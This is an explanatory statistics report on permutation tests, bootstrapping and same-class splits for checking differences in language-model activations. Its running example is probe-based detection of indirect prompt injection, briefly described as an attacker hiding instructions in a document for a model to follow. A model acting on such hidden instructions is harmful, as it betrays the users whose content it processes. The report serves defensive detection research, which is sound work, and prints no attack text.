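# Resampling and permutation controls for differences in neural network activations

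## What could make two sets of activations look different?

Resampling and permutation controls are statistical checks on findings that a neural network's internal state differs between two kinds of input. A researcher measures the difference on the real data, then measures it again many times on data rearranged so that the grouping means nothing. If the meaningless groups regularly differ by as much as the real ones, the original measurement is no evidence that the two kinds of input have different effects inside the network. Holt and Sullivan (2023) write in *Permutation tests for experimental data*, an introduction for economists, that the theory is more than 75 years old but became convenient only with fast computers. These checks are especially necessary for neural networks because each internal state consists of thousands of numbers, and two groups of prompts will always differ in some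 of them.

### From a prompt to a point

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token's activation at a layer is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that the model computes for it there. The model's designers choose the number of coordinates in this vector, written d. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and d = 4,096, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Just as two coordinates give a point on a map, 4,096 coordinates give a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the same formulas for distances and angles apply.

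A prompt of 500 tokens produces 500 activations at each layer, but comparing whole prompts usually requires one activation per prompt. Researchers commonly use the last token's activation. In models of this type, a token's activation can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last position has access to the entire prompt, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) explains. Some researchers average the activations over all tokens instead. With either method, each prompt is one point at a given layer, and a set of prompts is a cloud of points.

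Researchers have studied sets of activations for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, mentions a 1991 analysis of a small network's internal states. Researchers have also trained classifiers to recover properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer's activations, and the survey places the most productive years of this approach between 2016 and 2019.

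### The running example

The calculations use an example from security, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document, email or web page that a language model will process for someone else, hoping the model will follow it. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) call a text block with such an instruction poisoned and one without it clean. They built more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions with paragraphs and inserting an extra task into some of the paragraphs. They recorded last-token activations at every layer of six models, before and after each model processed the paragraph.

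A simple classifier trained on the change between the two recordings distinguished clean from poisoned examples with an AUC above 0.99. The AUC (also AUROC) is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen poisoned example higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) later used data from the same project to study the geometry of the two clouds.

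The running example is a much smaller version of this setting. It uses activations from one layer, at the last token of 100 clean prompts and 100 poisoned prompts, with d = 4,096. This gives 200 labelled points and about twenty times as many coordinates. We assume for now that the prompts are independent, so no two come from the same document or conversation. Real datasets often break this assumption (see "What should be shuffled when data points are not independent?").

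### Turning a cloud into a number

Nobody can look at 4,096 dimensions, so researchers compress the data into a statistic, a single number that they compute from a set of activations. The simplest is the distance between group means. Average the 100 clean vectors coordinate by coordinate to get $\bar{x}$, do the same with the poisoned ones to get $\bar{y}$, and compute

$$T = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{4096} (\bar{x}_j - \bar{y}_j)^2}.$$

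The difference between the means also gives a direction in activation space. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) computes this direction between posts about self-harm and control posts at every layer, and measures how far along it each post lies.

Another popular statistic is the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the label from the activation. A typical probe compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold. The analyst fits the weights on some of the points and tests them on the rest. Fay and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard kind of probe, on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned activations from the model Mistral 7B, with 70% of them for training. Test accuracy was 87% at layer 1 and 100% at layer 16.

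Two clouds can also share a centre but differ in shape, which the distance between means does not measure. Statistics of spread around a point can measure this, and Fay and colleagues use one that they call the local dispersion ratio. They take a point (in their case the change in an activation rather than the activation itself), find its k nearest neighbours, and work out the variance of those neighbours along perpendicular directions, from the largest variance $\lambda_1$ downwards. The ratio is essentially $(\lambda_2 + \lambda_3 + \dots)/\lambda_1$. It is close to zero when the neighbours lie nearly on a line and grows as they spread out in more directions. Its average over the clean points can then be compared with its average over the poisoned points.

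### Five explanations of a gap

An analyst who computes one of these statistics may find that the means differ, that the probe's accuracy is above 50%, or that one class is more spread out than the other. Five things could cause such a gap, and several can contribute at once.

The most familiar cause is sampling noise. A different sample of 100 clean prompts would have had a slightly different mean. If one coordinate's values have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, the difference between two averages of 100 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/100 + 1/100} \approx 0.14$, even when both groups come from the same source. We can estimate how large these chance differences get by shuffling the labels (see "How does shuffling labels show what chance would produce?") or by comparing one random part of the clean prompts with another (see "What do clean-against-clean and mixed splits show?").

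Some statistics are also biased away from zero. Noise in a single coordinate raises the difference as often as it lowers it, so it would average out over many repetitions of the study. But a distance adds up 4,096 squared errors, none of which can be negative, so averaging distances over repetitions does not remove the bias. Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, with patterns of brain activity. *Representational models* explains that because the noise is squared and summed, the expected distance always exceeds the true one. If the noise is unequal, the bias differs from one pair of conditions to the next and, as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out, the pattern of distances acquires structure that the underlying representations lack. (See "Why do distances and similarity scores come out above zero when nothing is there?") Probes are similarly biased if the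 analyst scores them on their own training points (see "Why can randomly labelled points be separated perfectly in high dimensions?").

Two sets of activations can also look different because the analyst ran many tests. Someone who tests all 32 layers of a model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would get at least one false alarm with probability $1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 81\%$ if the layers were independent. They are not, so the true figure is probably lower, but trying different token positions, statistics and settings adds more chances for a false alarm. In a well-known cautionary example from 2009, brain imaging researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

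*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect with a language model that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The researchers passed 300 film reviews through it, averaged the activations over tokens, and tested whether activations along many directions at many layers correlated with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations passed the usual 5% threshold. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect these correlations to remain significant after a correction.

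Ordinary parameter tuning can also enlarge a difference. Fay and colleagues tried several neighbourhood sizes for their dispersion ratio and chose k = 30 by looking for the largest average difference between clean and poisoned activations. They corrected for testing several layers, but not for the choice of k. The gap may still be real, but a fair chance baseline has to select its best k through the same search (see "How should chance be measured for a trained probe or a searched-for result?").

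A gap that survives all this may still come from a confound, a property other than the one of interest that also differs between the classes. Poisoned prompts, for example, contain an extra instruction, so they tend to be longer. Abdelnabi and colleagues added longer, multi-paragraph texts to their test data because of this risk. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows how strong a confound can be in experiments on AI agents. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier without access to the model, using only four numbers describing the position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. It reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. In applications familiar from training, the median AUC of ordinary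 probes fell from 0.99 to 0.87. This is still far above the chance level of 0.5, so the probes had also picked up part of the injection. Unlike noise or search, a confound produces a real gap that will appear again in fresh data of the same kind, so shuffling labels cannot expose it (see "What can a label shuffle not rule out?").

The remaining explanation is the property the analyst meant to study, and it helps to specify exactly what that property is. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to detect malicious banners in the screenshots that an AI agent views, and it reached an AUC of 0.998. They then replaced the banners' text with gibberish of the same length. On 20 test cases, the probe did not reliably score the malicious banners above the gibberish ones. A test this small could have missed a moderate difference, but the AUC of 0.998 alone did not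 prove that the probe responded to malicious content rather than to the presence of a banner. The section "What do these controls establish together, and what do they leave open?" covers how far a full set of controls narrows the possibilities.

### The vocabulary of chance

To compare a gap with chance, an analyst needs a null hypothesis, which is a precise version of "nothing is there". In the running example, the null hypothesis is usually that clean and poisoned activations come from the same distribution. The null distribution describes which values the statistic takes, and how often, when the null hypothesis holds. The p-value is the share of the null distribution that is at least as extreme as the observed value. If 2% of the distances in the null distribution are at least as large as the observed distance, p = 0.02.

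A p-value of 0.02 is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't be read as a 2% chance that the null hypothesis is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value relative to every assumption behind the calculation, including the assumption that nobody chose the analysis for its small p-value. When p is small, at least one assumption may be false, but we can't tell which from the p-value alone. With activations, an undisclosed search over layers can produce p = 0.001, and so can a difference in prompt length.

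Analysts often fix a cut-off in advance, usually 0.05, and report a difference when p is at or below it. The test's false positive rate is how often it reports a difference when there is none, and its power is how often it reports a difference of a given size when there is one. In the running example, a single coordinate again has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. An ordinary two-sided test at the 0.05 cut-off detects a true difference in means of 0.4 about 81% of the time, but a difference of 0.2 only about 29% of the time, so a negative result would be weak evidence against a difference that small (see "What does it mean when a control finds no difference?").

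Those figures of 0.4 and 0.2 are effect sizes, which measure how big a difference is regardless of the number of prompts. The usual measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two means by the within-class standard deviation. (Its d does not refer to the number of dimensions.) A p-value depends on both the effect size and the sample size. An observed difference of 0.05 standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.72 with 100 prompts per class and p ≈ 0.0004 with 10,000. The American Statistical Association therefore advises researchers to report effect sizes with their uncertainty and not to equate statistical significance with practical importance. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* repeats this advice. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* uses Cohen's d along the direction between the class means. If an analyst finds that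 direction and computes the effect size on the same points, the result is too large, because the direction already fits the noise in those points.

### Shuffling, bootstrapping and subsampling

Researchers loosely use "resampling" for several procedures that are used to answer different questions. In the running example, shuffling labels means keeping all 200 points and randomly reassigning the 100 "clean" and 100 "poisoned" labels among them. Every point still appears exactly once, but its label no longer carries information about it. Recomputing the statistic after each of many shuffles gives the null distribution used in a permutation test.

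The bootstrap leaves the labels unchanged. It draws 100 points with replacement from the 100 clean ones, so some points appear more than once and about 37 do not appear, and it does the same for the poisoned ones. If the real data contain a gap, the bootstrapped data contain it too. The spread of the results therefore indicates how precisely the analyst has measured the gap, but not what the statistic would look like without one. Holt and Sullivan also note that permutation methods work well in small samples, whereas the attractive properties of the bootstrap usually hold only as samples grow large.

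Drawing subsamples means taking some of the points without replacement, say 50 of the 100 clean ones. Analysts often do this to reduce computation. Fay and colleagues used 64 subsamples per class because their geometric method could not handle the full dataset. An analyst can also draw two subsamples that do not overlap and compare them. If both come from the clean prompts, this is a same-class split, and poisoning cannot explain any difference between them.

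## How does shuffling labels show what chance would produce?

If poisoning had no effect on activations, the labels "clean" and "poisoned" would be arbitrary, and any other way of assigning 100 labels of each kind would have been as likely as the real one. The statistics computed from shuffled labels in a permutation test therefore show what chance would produce.

### The procedure

In the running example, with the distance between group means as the statistic, the steps are:

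1. Compute the distance $T_0$ with the real labels.
2. Pool all 200 activations, then label a random 100 of them "clean" and the other 100 "poisoned".
3. Recompute the distance with the new labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled distances, $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
5. Count the shuffled distances that are at least as large as $T_0$. If there are b of them, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}.$$

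If 12 of 999 shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, p = 13/1,000 = 0.013. Step 3 has to repeat the whole procedure that produced the original number, which for a probe includes the training (see "How should chance be measured for a trained probe or a searched-for result?").

### Four points against four

The idea goes back to an experiment that Ronald Fisher described in 1935, which Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024) retell in *Randomization Inference*. A colleague claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four with milk first and four with tea first, and presented them in random order. There are $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ ways to divide eight cups into these two groups of four, so someone who was guessing would divide them correctly with probability 1/70.

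Four clean and four poisoned activations can also be labelled in 70 ways. Suppose that one coordinate has the values 1, 2, 4 and 6 in the clean activations and 5, 7, 8 and 9 in the poisoned ones. The poisoned mean is higher by 7.25 − 3.25 = 4. To match this gap, the four values labelled "poisoned" must add up to at least 29. Only two of the 70 assignments meet this condition, the real one and the one that labels 6, 7, 8 and 9 as poisoned, so the one-sided p-value is 2/70 ≈ 0.029. If the poisoned activations had held the four highest values, p would have been 1/70 ≈ 0.014, the smallest one-sided p-value possible for a dataset of this size.

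A two-sided test also counts the two assignments in which the clean mean is higher by 4 or more, so p rises to 4/70 ≈ 0.057 and the result no longer passes the 0.05 cut-off. The distance between means behaves like a two-sided statistic because it has no sign. Swapping the group names leaves it unchanged, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/70 with four points per group. With three per group, the smallest is 2/20 = 0.1, so no result can pass. The running example has about $9 \times 10^{58}$ assignments, so the number of shuffles, rather than the number of prompts, limits how small its p-value can be.

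### Why the false positive rate holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. Under the null hypothesis, the 200 activations are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping their labels does not change their joint distribution. If we saw the 200 activations without their labels, each of the M possible labellings would be equally likely to be the real one.

Now compute a p-value for every labelling, as the share of all M labellings with a statistic at least as large. At most 5% of the labellings can have a p-value of 0.05 or less, because only the top 5% of a ranking can be in the top 5%. The real labelling is a random pick from the M, so it has at most a 5% chance of being one of these. For a general cut-off α, let $\phi(g) = 1$ if the test would report a difference under labelling g, and 0 otherwise. Then

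$$P(\text{false positive} \mid \text{pool}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{g} \phi(g) \le \frac{\alpha M}{M} = \alpha.$$

This holds for every pool of activations, so it also holds on average over pools. Ritzwoller and colleagues give a version of this proof that breaks ties at random, which makes the rate exactly α. They attribute it to Wassily Hoeffding (1952).

The argument holds for any statistic and any number of prompts and coordinates, and it does not require a normal distribution. The coordinates can be correlated, because shuffling the labels keeps each activation vector intact. This makes permutation tests attractive when d = 4,096 and there are only 200 points, where formulas that rely on large samples are hard to trust. The argument does require exchangeability, which fails when the prompts are not independent (see "What should be shuffled when data points are not independent?"). It also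 does not guarantee power, since a statistic that ignored the activations and returned a random number would still have the correct false positive rate.

### Why a few hundred random shuffles are enough

Running all $9 \times 10^{58}$ shuffles is impossible, but a random sample of them, such as 999, is enough for a valid test. Hemerik and Goeman (2014) prove in *Exact testing with random permutations* that the false positive rate stays at or below α for any number of random shuffles, provided that the real labelling is counted along with them. Given the pool, the real labelling and the B random ones are all independent, equally likely picks from the same set of labellings. $T_0$ is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, and ties can only make p larger. With 19 shuffles, p can be as low as 0.05 only if $T_0$ exceeds all 19 shuffled values, which happens by chance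 at most once in 20 times.

Using a small number of shuffles, B, reduces power and repeatability but does not cause extra false alarms. If the p-value from all labellings were 0.05, the p-value from 999 random shuffles would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.007, compared with about 0.002 for 9,999 shuffles.

Hemerik and Goeman's proof requires the shuffles to form a mathematical group, a set in which undoing one permutation, or doing one after another, always gives a permutation that is also in the set. All permutations of 200 points form a group, but "balanced" permutations, in which each new class gets exactly half of its points from each original class, do not. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Southworth and colleagues that balanced permutations can make p-values much too small,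 especially at strict cut-offs. Balanced permutations seem appealing because they cancel any real difference between the classes. They are stratified mixed splits in this report's terms (see "What do clean-against-clean and mixed splits show?").

Ramdas and colleagues show this kind of failure with four points from the same distribution, two in each group. The statistic is the sum of the first group. The analyst uses only three permutations: the original order and two different ways of exchanging the groups. Both exchanges give the same sum, so p is 1/3 whenever the first group has the larger sum in the original order. That happens half the time, but a valid test would give a p-value of 1/3 or less at most a third of the time. Adding the permutation that swaps the points within each group makes the set a mathematical group, and the p-value in the same situation becomes 2/4. An analyst who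 has to use an incomplete set can restore validity with a method from Ramdas and colleagues, which draws one extra permutation from the set at random and combines its inverse with each of the others.

### Why p is never zero

Many analysts leave out the two 1s in the formula and report b/B, which is zero whenever no shuffle reaches the real value. Phipson and Smyth (2010) object to this in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. The full set of possible labellings includes the real one, so a p-value computed from all of them cannot be zero, and sampling only some of them cannot provide stronger evidence.

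The error is small for a single test. At a cut-off of 0.05, b/B gives a false positive rate of 5.9% with 100 shuffles and 9.5% with 20. The error becomes serious with many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero, and these will remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. Testing each of the 4,096 coordinates in the running example with 1,000 shuffles each should likewise produce about four such zeros at every layer.

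With the correct formula, 1,000 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/1,001. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple testing, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 4,096 coordinates, the cut-off becomes about 0.000012, and no coordinate can pass with fewer than 81,919 shuffles.

The statisticians Pesarin and Salmaso object to the added 1, according to the blog post *Biased, as it should be* (2013). They argue that the real value follows the same distribution as the shuffled ones only if the null hypothesis is true, so it does not belong among them when there is an effect. This is correct, but the false positive rate only concerns cases in which the null hypothesis is true. When there is an effect, including the real value raises p by at most 1/(B + 1). A better reason to depart from the formula is that it is slightly too cautious when there are few distinct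 labellings, because random shuffles may then repeat the real one. With four points in each group, there are only 70 labellings, so it is easier to list them all.

The lowest p-value a permutation test can give is little guide to the size of an effect. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) trained probes on 636 sentences scored for the speaker's state of mind. Zhao compared five sets of representations, with two statistics for each and 200 label shuffles per test. No shuffle did as well as the real labels, so all ten p-values were the minimum possible, 1/201 ≈ 0.005. Yet the share of the variation in scores that the probes explained ranged from 63% to 79%, so the p-values cannot be used to rank the five sets of representations.

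### Equal distributions or equal means?

The proof assumed that clean and poisoned activations come from the same distribution, which is a stronger hypothesis than equal means. If the two classes have the same mean but different spreads, a shuffle test on the difference in means may report a difference far more than 5% of the time.

Consider a single coordinate, with $n_c$ clean prompts, $n_p$ poisoned prompts, and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_p$. The real difference in means has variance

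$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n_p}.$$

After a shuffle, both groups are mixtures of the two classes and have roughly the pooled variance. Working this through gives a shuffled difference with variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n_c}.$$

Shuffling labels produces differences in means whose variance is roughly each group's variance divided by the other group's sample size. Suppose there are 180 clean prompts with a standard deviation of 1 and 20 poisoned prompts with a standard deviation of 3. Chance differences between the real groups' means have a standard deviation of 0.67, but the shuffled differences have a standard deviation of 0.32. A two-sided test at the 0.05 cut-off would therefore give a false positive in about 36% of studies where the true means are equal. If the sample sizes are reversed, the shuffled standard deviation is 0.67 and the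 real one is 0.32, so the test would miss many real differences.

With equal group sizes the two expressions agree. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, confirm that a test on means is valid in large samples if either the group sizes or the variances are equal. The 100-against-100 design of the running example therefore protects a test on means, and an analyst with many more clean than poisoned prompts can get the same protection by randomly discarding clean ones until the groups are equal. Equal group sizes do not protect a test on medians. In one of their simulations, two normal distributions had the same median but different spreads, and a median test with 401 points per group rejected 22% of the time instead of 5%.

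A rejection caused by a difference in spread supports the claim that the model processes poisoned prompts differently in some way, but it is a false alarm if the claim is that poisoning pushes activations in a particular direction. Ritzwoller and colleagues point out that when the test over-rejects, the analyst may even get the direction wrong and conclude that the group with the slightly lower true mean has the higher one. In extreme cases, this happens nearly half the time.

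### Dividing by a standard error

The repair is to divide the difference by an estimate of its own standard error, which statisticians call studentizing:

$$S = \frac{\bar{x} - \bar{y}}{\sqrt{s_x^2/n_c + s_y^2/n_p}}.$$

Here $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the sample variances of the two groups, which the analyst recomputes in every shuffle. The shuffled differences may still have the wrong spread, but S divides each one by its own standard error. In large samples, both the real S and the shuffled S follow a standard normal distribution when the means are equal, so the comparison is fair again.

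Chung and Romano prove that the studentized test has a false positive rate of exactly α when the two distributions are identical. When only the means (or medians) are equal, the rate approaches α as the samples grow, but this can be slow. In the simulation with medians, the studentized test rejected 14.6% of the time with groups of 13 and 21, and 5.3% of the time with 401 in each group.

Studentizing is harder to apply to whole activations. The natural extension, a version of Hotelling's $T^2$ statistic, multiplies the vector of mean differences by the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix. With 200 points and 4,096 coordinates, the usual estimate of that matrix has no inverse. An analyst could instead choose one direction in advance, using separate data, and studentize the difference along it. The analyst could also take the largest studentized difference over all coordinates. *Prepivoted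 permutation tests* (2021) describes how Chung and Romano made tests of this type approximately valid by adding a bootstrap step. This result also relies on a large sample, and 200 points may be too few in 4,096 dimensions.

### Statistics for whole distributions

A test on means also has the opposite weakness of missing classes whose distributions differ only in shape. A label shuffle tests whether whole distributions are equal, so it makes sense to pair it with a statistic that is zero only when they are equal.

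The energy distance compares distances between the classes with distances within them. Let X and X′ be two independent clean activations, and Y and Y′ two independent poisoned ones. Then

$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,E\|X - Y\| - E\|X - X'\| - E\|Y - Y'\|,$$

where E stands for the average over the distribution and $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary distance. As Chakraborty and Zhang (2019) explain in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, this is never negative, and it is zero only if X and Y have the same distribution. Suppose that a coordinate is always 0 for clean prompts and is −1 or +1 with equal probability for poisoned ones. The means are equal. The average distance is 1 between the classes, 0 between two clean points and 1 between two poisoned points, so the energy distance is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1.

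Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, replaces distance with a measure of similarity called a kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x, y) = \exp(-\|x - y\|^2 / 2\gamma^2)$, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E\,k(X, X') + E\,k(Y, Y') - 2\,E\,k(X, Y).$$

The name maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) comes from an equivalent definition, which *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) also uses. Under this definition, MMD is the largest difference between a function's mean on clean activations and its mean on poisoned ones, over all functions in a certain family of smooth functions. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is also zero only when the two distributions are equal. The energy distance is, up to a constant factor, a squared MMD with a kernel built from distances.

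Choosing the bandwidth γ requires care in high dimensions. If each of 4,096 independent coordinates has a standard deviation of 1, two random points are about 90 apart. With γ = 1, any two different points have a similarity of practically zero, so the statistic carries no information. Analysts often set γ to the median distance between points, which puts typical similarities near 0.6. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that MMD² values from different kernels are not comparable, and it compares kernels by the power of their permutation tests instead.

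The analyst can estimate either statistic from data by replacing each average over the distribution with an average over pairs of different points. The 200 activations form 19,900 pairs, and the analyst computes their distances only once, so shuffling takes little further computation. A shuffle only changes which pairs count as "within a class" and which as "between classes", as Zhu and Shao (2019) show in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*.

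The guarantee of detecting any difference weakens as d grows. Zhu and Shao prove that in high dimensions, permutation tests with the energy distance or a Gaussian MMD mainly detect differences in the means and variances of individual coordinates. A squared distance adds up thousands of terms, so almost all pairs of points are nearly the same distance apart. Over such a narrow range, the square root in the distance formula is nearly linear. If it were exactly linear, the energy distance would reduce to a multiple of the squared distance between the means. The tests could therefore miss a change that affected only the correlations between coordinates. These results assume that the coordinates are only weakly dependent. Activations can be strongly correlated, so the loss of sensitivity may be smaller in practice, but a "distribution-level" test with 4,096 coordinates and 200 points may be little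 more than a test of means and overall spread.

*Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) offers an alternative to shuffling. It shows that the studentized MMD approaches a normal distribution as the dimension and the sample size both grow. Using that distribution takes less computation than shuffling but gives up the exact guarantee.

### Other things to shuffle

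Researchers also shuffle things other than class labels, and each kind of shuffle tests a different null hypothesis. Suppose a researcher runs the same 200 prompts through two models and finds that prompts far apart in one model tend to be far apart in the other. To test this, the researcher keeps both sets of activations and shuffles which prompt in the first model is paired with which prompt in the second. Ramdas and colleagues use the same design to test whether two variables are independent. The test could give a significant result merely because both models separate clean from poisoned prompts. Shuffling the pairing only within each class removes that explanation.

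A researcher can also shuffle each coordinate's values separately among the points of one class. Every coordinate keeps its mean and variance within the class, but the correlations between coordinates disappear, apart from sampling noise. The difference between the class means does not change, so this shuffle cannot test whether the classes differ. It can show whether a result, such as a probe's accuracy, depends on those correlations.

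Shuffling neuron indices, the numbers that identify the coordinates, is the riskiest kind of shuffle. Renumbering the neurons in the same way for every prompt leaves all distances unchanged, so it doesn't test the distance between means. Researchers may still want to know whether a chosen set of 50 neurons differs more between the classes than 50 random neurons do. This comparison treats neurons as exchangeable, which they usually are not. Phipson and Smyth warn against the equivalent practice with genes, which also vary together. If 50 neurons have pairwise correlations of 0.1, their average has almost six times the variance it would have if they were independent. A group of related neurons can therefore stand out from random sets even when poisoning has no effect.

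| What the researcher shuffles | What it keeps | What it breaks | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | Every activation vector, with its internal correlations, and the group sizes | The link between class and activation | Whether the classes have the same distribution |
| Pairing of inputs between two models | Each model's full set of activations | The link between the two models' activations for the same prompt | Whether the two models' activations are independent across prompts |
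| Values of each coordinate within a class | The mean and variance of each coordinate in each class | Correlations between coordinates within a class | Whether a result depends on those correlations |
| Neuron indices | The set of per-neuron results | The link between a neuron and its result, along with the correlations inside a chosen set | Whether a chosen set of neurons stands out, but only if neurons are exchangeable |

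## What do clean-against-clean and mixed splits show?

A label shuffle produces two groups that each contain both clean and poisoned prompts. Analysts also form groups in other ways, for example by dividing the clean prompts into two random halves. In each of these splits, the groups differ only by chance, so there should be no systematic difference between them. If one appears, something is wrong with the data or the calculation. The splits also show how much a statistic varies by chance, although it varies more in some kinds of split than in others.

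### Four ways to form the groups

For a clean-against-clean split, the analyst shuffles the clean prompts, assigns the first half to group A and the second half to group B, and computes the statistic exactly as in the real comparison. The result depends on the split, so the analyst repeats the procedure many times.

A poisoned-against-poisoned split follows the same steps with the poisoned prompts. It is worth running separately because poisoned activations may vary more than clean ones. A model can carry out an injected instruction, refuse it or ignore it, and these outcomes may produce different activations.

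A random mixed split divides all 200 prompts at random into two groups of 100. This is equivalent to shuffling the labels, so many such splits give the null distribution of the permutation test. Each group contains 50 poisoned prompts on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a split with 54 poisoned prompts in one group and 46 in the other is ordinary.

A stratified mixed split removes this variation. The analyst divides the clean prompts and the poisoned prompts separately, so that each group gets exactly 50 clean and 50 poisoned prompts.

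A same-class split halves the sample, so 100 clean prompts give only 50 per group. To match a real comparison of 100 against 100, the analyst can either use 200 clean prompts or repeat the real comparison with 50 prompts per class. Matching sample sizes is especially important for distances, which come out larger in small samples even when the groups have no real difference (see "Why do distances and similarity scores come out above zero when nothing is there?").

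### Where each split centres and how far it spreads

Suppose each prompt has a single score, such as its activation's position along a direction the analyst fixed in advance. Scores have variance $s^2$ within each class, and the poisoned mean is higher than the clean mean by $g$. Groups A and B each have $n$ prompts, with mean scores $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$, and the statistic is $D = \bar{a} - \bar{b}$.

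D averages exactly zero over all possible splits of each of the four kinds, because every split has an equally likely mirror image, with groups A and B swapped, whose D has the same size but the opposite sign. This is true for any set of prompts, and also for statistics more complicated than a mean, as long as the analyst computes the same quantity for both groups and subtracts.

The spread takes a little more work. In a same-class split, each group mean has variance $s^2/n$, so

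$$\text{Var}(D) = \frac{2s^2}{n}.$$

In a stratified mixed split, half of each group is poisoned, so the gap g raises both group means by g/2 and cancels in their difference. Only the variation within classes remains, and the variance of the difference is again $2s^2/n$.

In a random mixed split, the gap doesn't fully cancel. Let K be the number of poisoned prompts in group A, so that group B has n − K. Moving one more poisoned prompt into A, in exchange for a clean one, raises the expected difference by 2g/n. The variance of K is about n/8, so uneven composition adds $(2g/n)^2 \times n/8 = g^2/2n$ to the variance of D. The total is

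$$\text{Var}(D) \approx \frac{2s^2}{n} + \frac{g^2}{2n} = \frac{2}{n}\left(s^2 + \frac{g^2}{4}\right).$$

The term in brackets is simply the variance of the scores when we treat the two classes as one pool. With s = 1, g = 1 and n = 100, the results are:

| Comparison | Centre of D | Variance of D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned against clean (the real comparison) | 1 | 0.020 | 0.141 |
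| Clean against clean | 0 | 0.020 | 0.141 |
| Poisoned against poisoned | 0 | 0.020 | 0.141 |
| Mixed, stratified | 0 | 0.020 | 0.141 |
| Mixed at random | 0 | 0.025 | 0.158 |

The real gap of 1 is about seven standard deviations of a same-class split and about six of a random mixed split, so the choice between them makes no practical difference here. The choice matters more when groups are small. As the real gap g grows, the spread of the random mixed splits grows in proportion, so with n prompts per group the gap cannot exceed about $\sqrt{2n-1}$ of their standard deviations. That limit is 14 with 100 prompts per group and 2.6 with four.

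### Which split to use for what

Stratified splits can make the p-values of a permutation test too small. Suppose two clean and two poisoned scores all come from the same distribution. Four scores can form two pairs in three ways, and the gap between pair means is largest when one pair has the two lowest scores and the other has the two highest. The real labels produce this pairing one time in three. When they do, all four stratified labellings give a smaller gap, because each puts one clean and one poisoned score in each group. The p-value is then (1 + 0)/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A valid two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.2 or less at most 20% of the time, but this one does so 33% of the time.

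The error shrinks as groups grow. With 100 prompts per group and a difference in means as the statistic, a test that uses stratified splits has a false positive rate of about 5.1% at the 0.05 cut-off. Random mixed splits take no more effort, though, and their guarantee on the false positive rate is exact.

Stratified splits better show how noisy the real comparison is when the classes have unequal variances. If the clean and poisoned standard deviations are $s_c$ and $s_p$, the real difference in means and the difference in a stratified split both have variance $(s_c^2 + s_p^2)/n$. A clean-against-clean split has variance $2s_c^2/n$, which can be far too small. With $s_c = 1$, $s_p = 3$ and $n = 100$, the standard deviation is 0.14 for clean splits, 0.42 for poisoned splits, and 0.32 for both stratified splits and the real comparison. An observed gap of 0.3 would be about two standard deviations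 of the clean splits, but less than one standard deviation of the real comparison.

Same-class splits are best for testing whether the analysis itself (the code, the statistic and the sampling procedure) reports a difference between two groups of the same kind.

### What a departure from the pattern means

If the average over many random splits is clearly different from zero, the likely causes are a split that was not random or a calculation that treated the groups differently. The activations themselves can't be the cause, because the mirror-image argument holds for any activations. Data files are often sorted by source or attack type, for instance, so the first half of a file is not a random half. The code may also treat the groups differently, for instance by fitting a direction or a scaling factor on group A and applying it to both.

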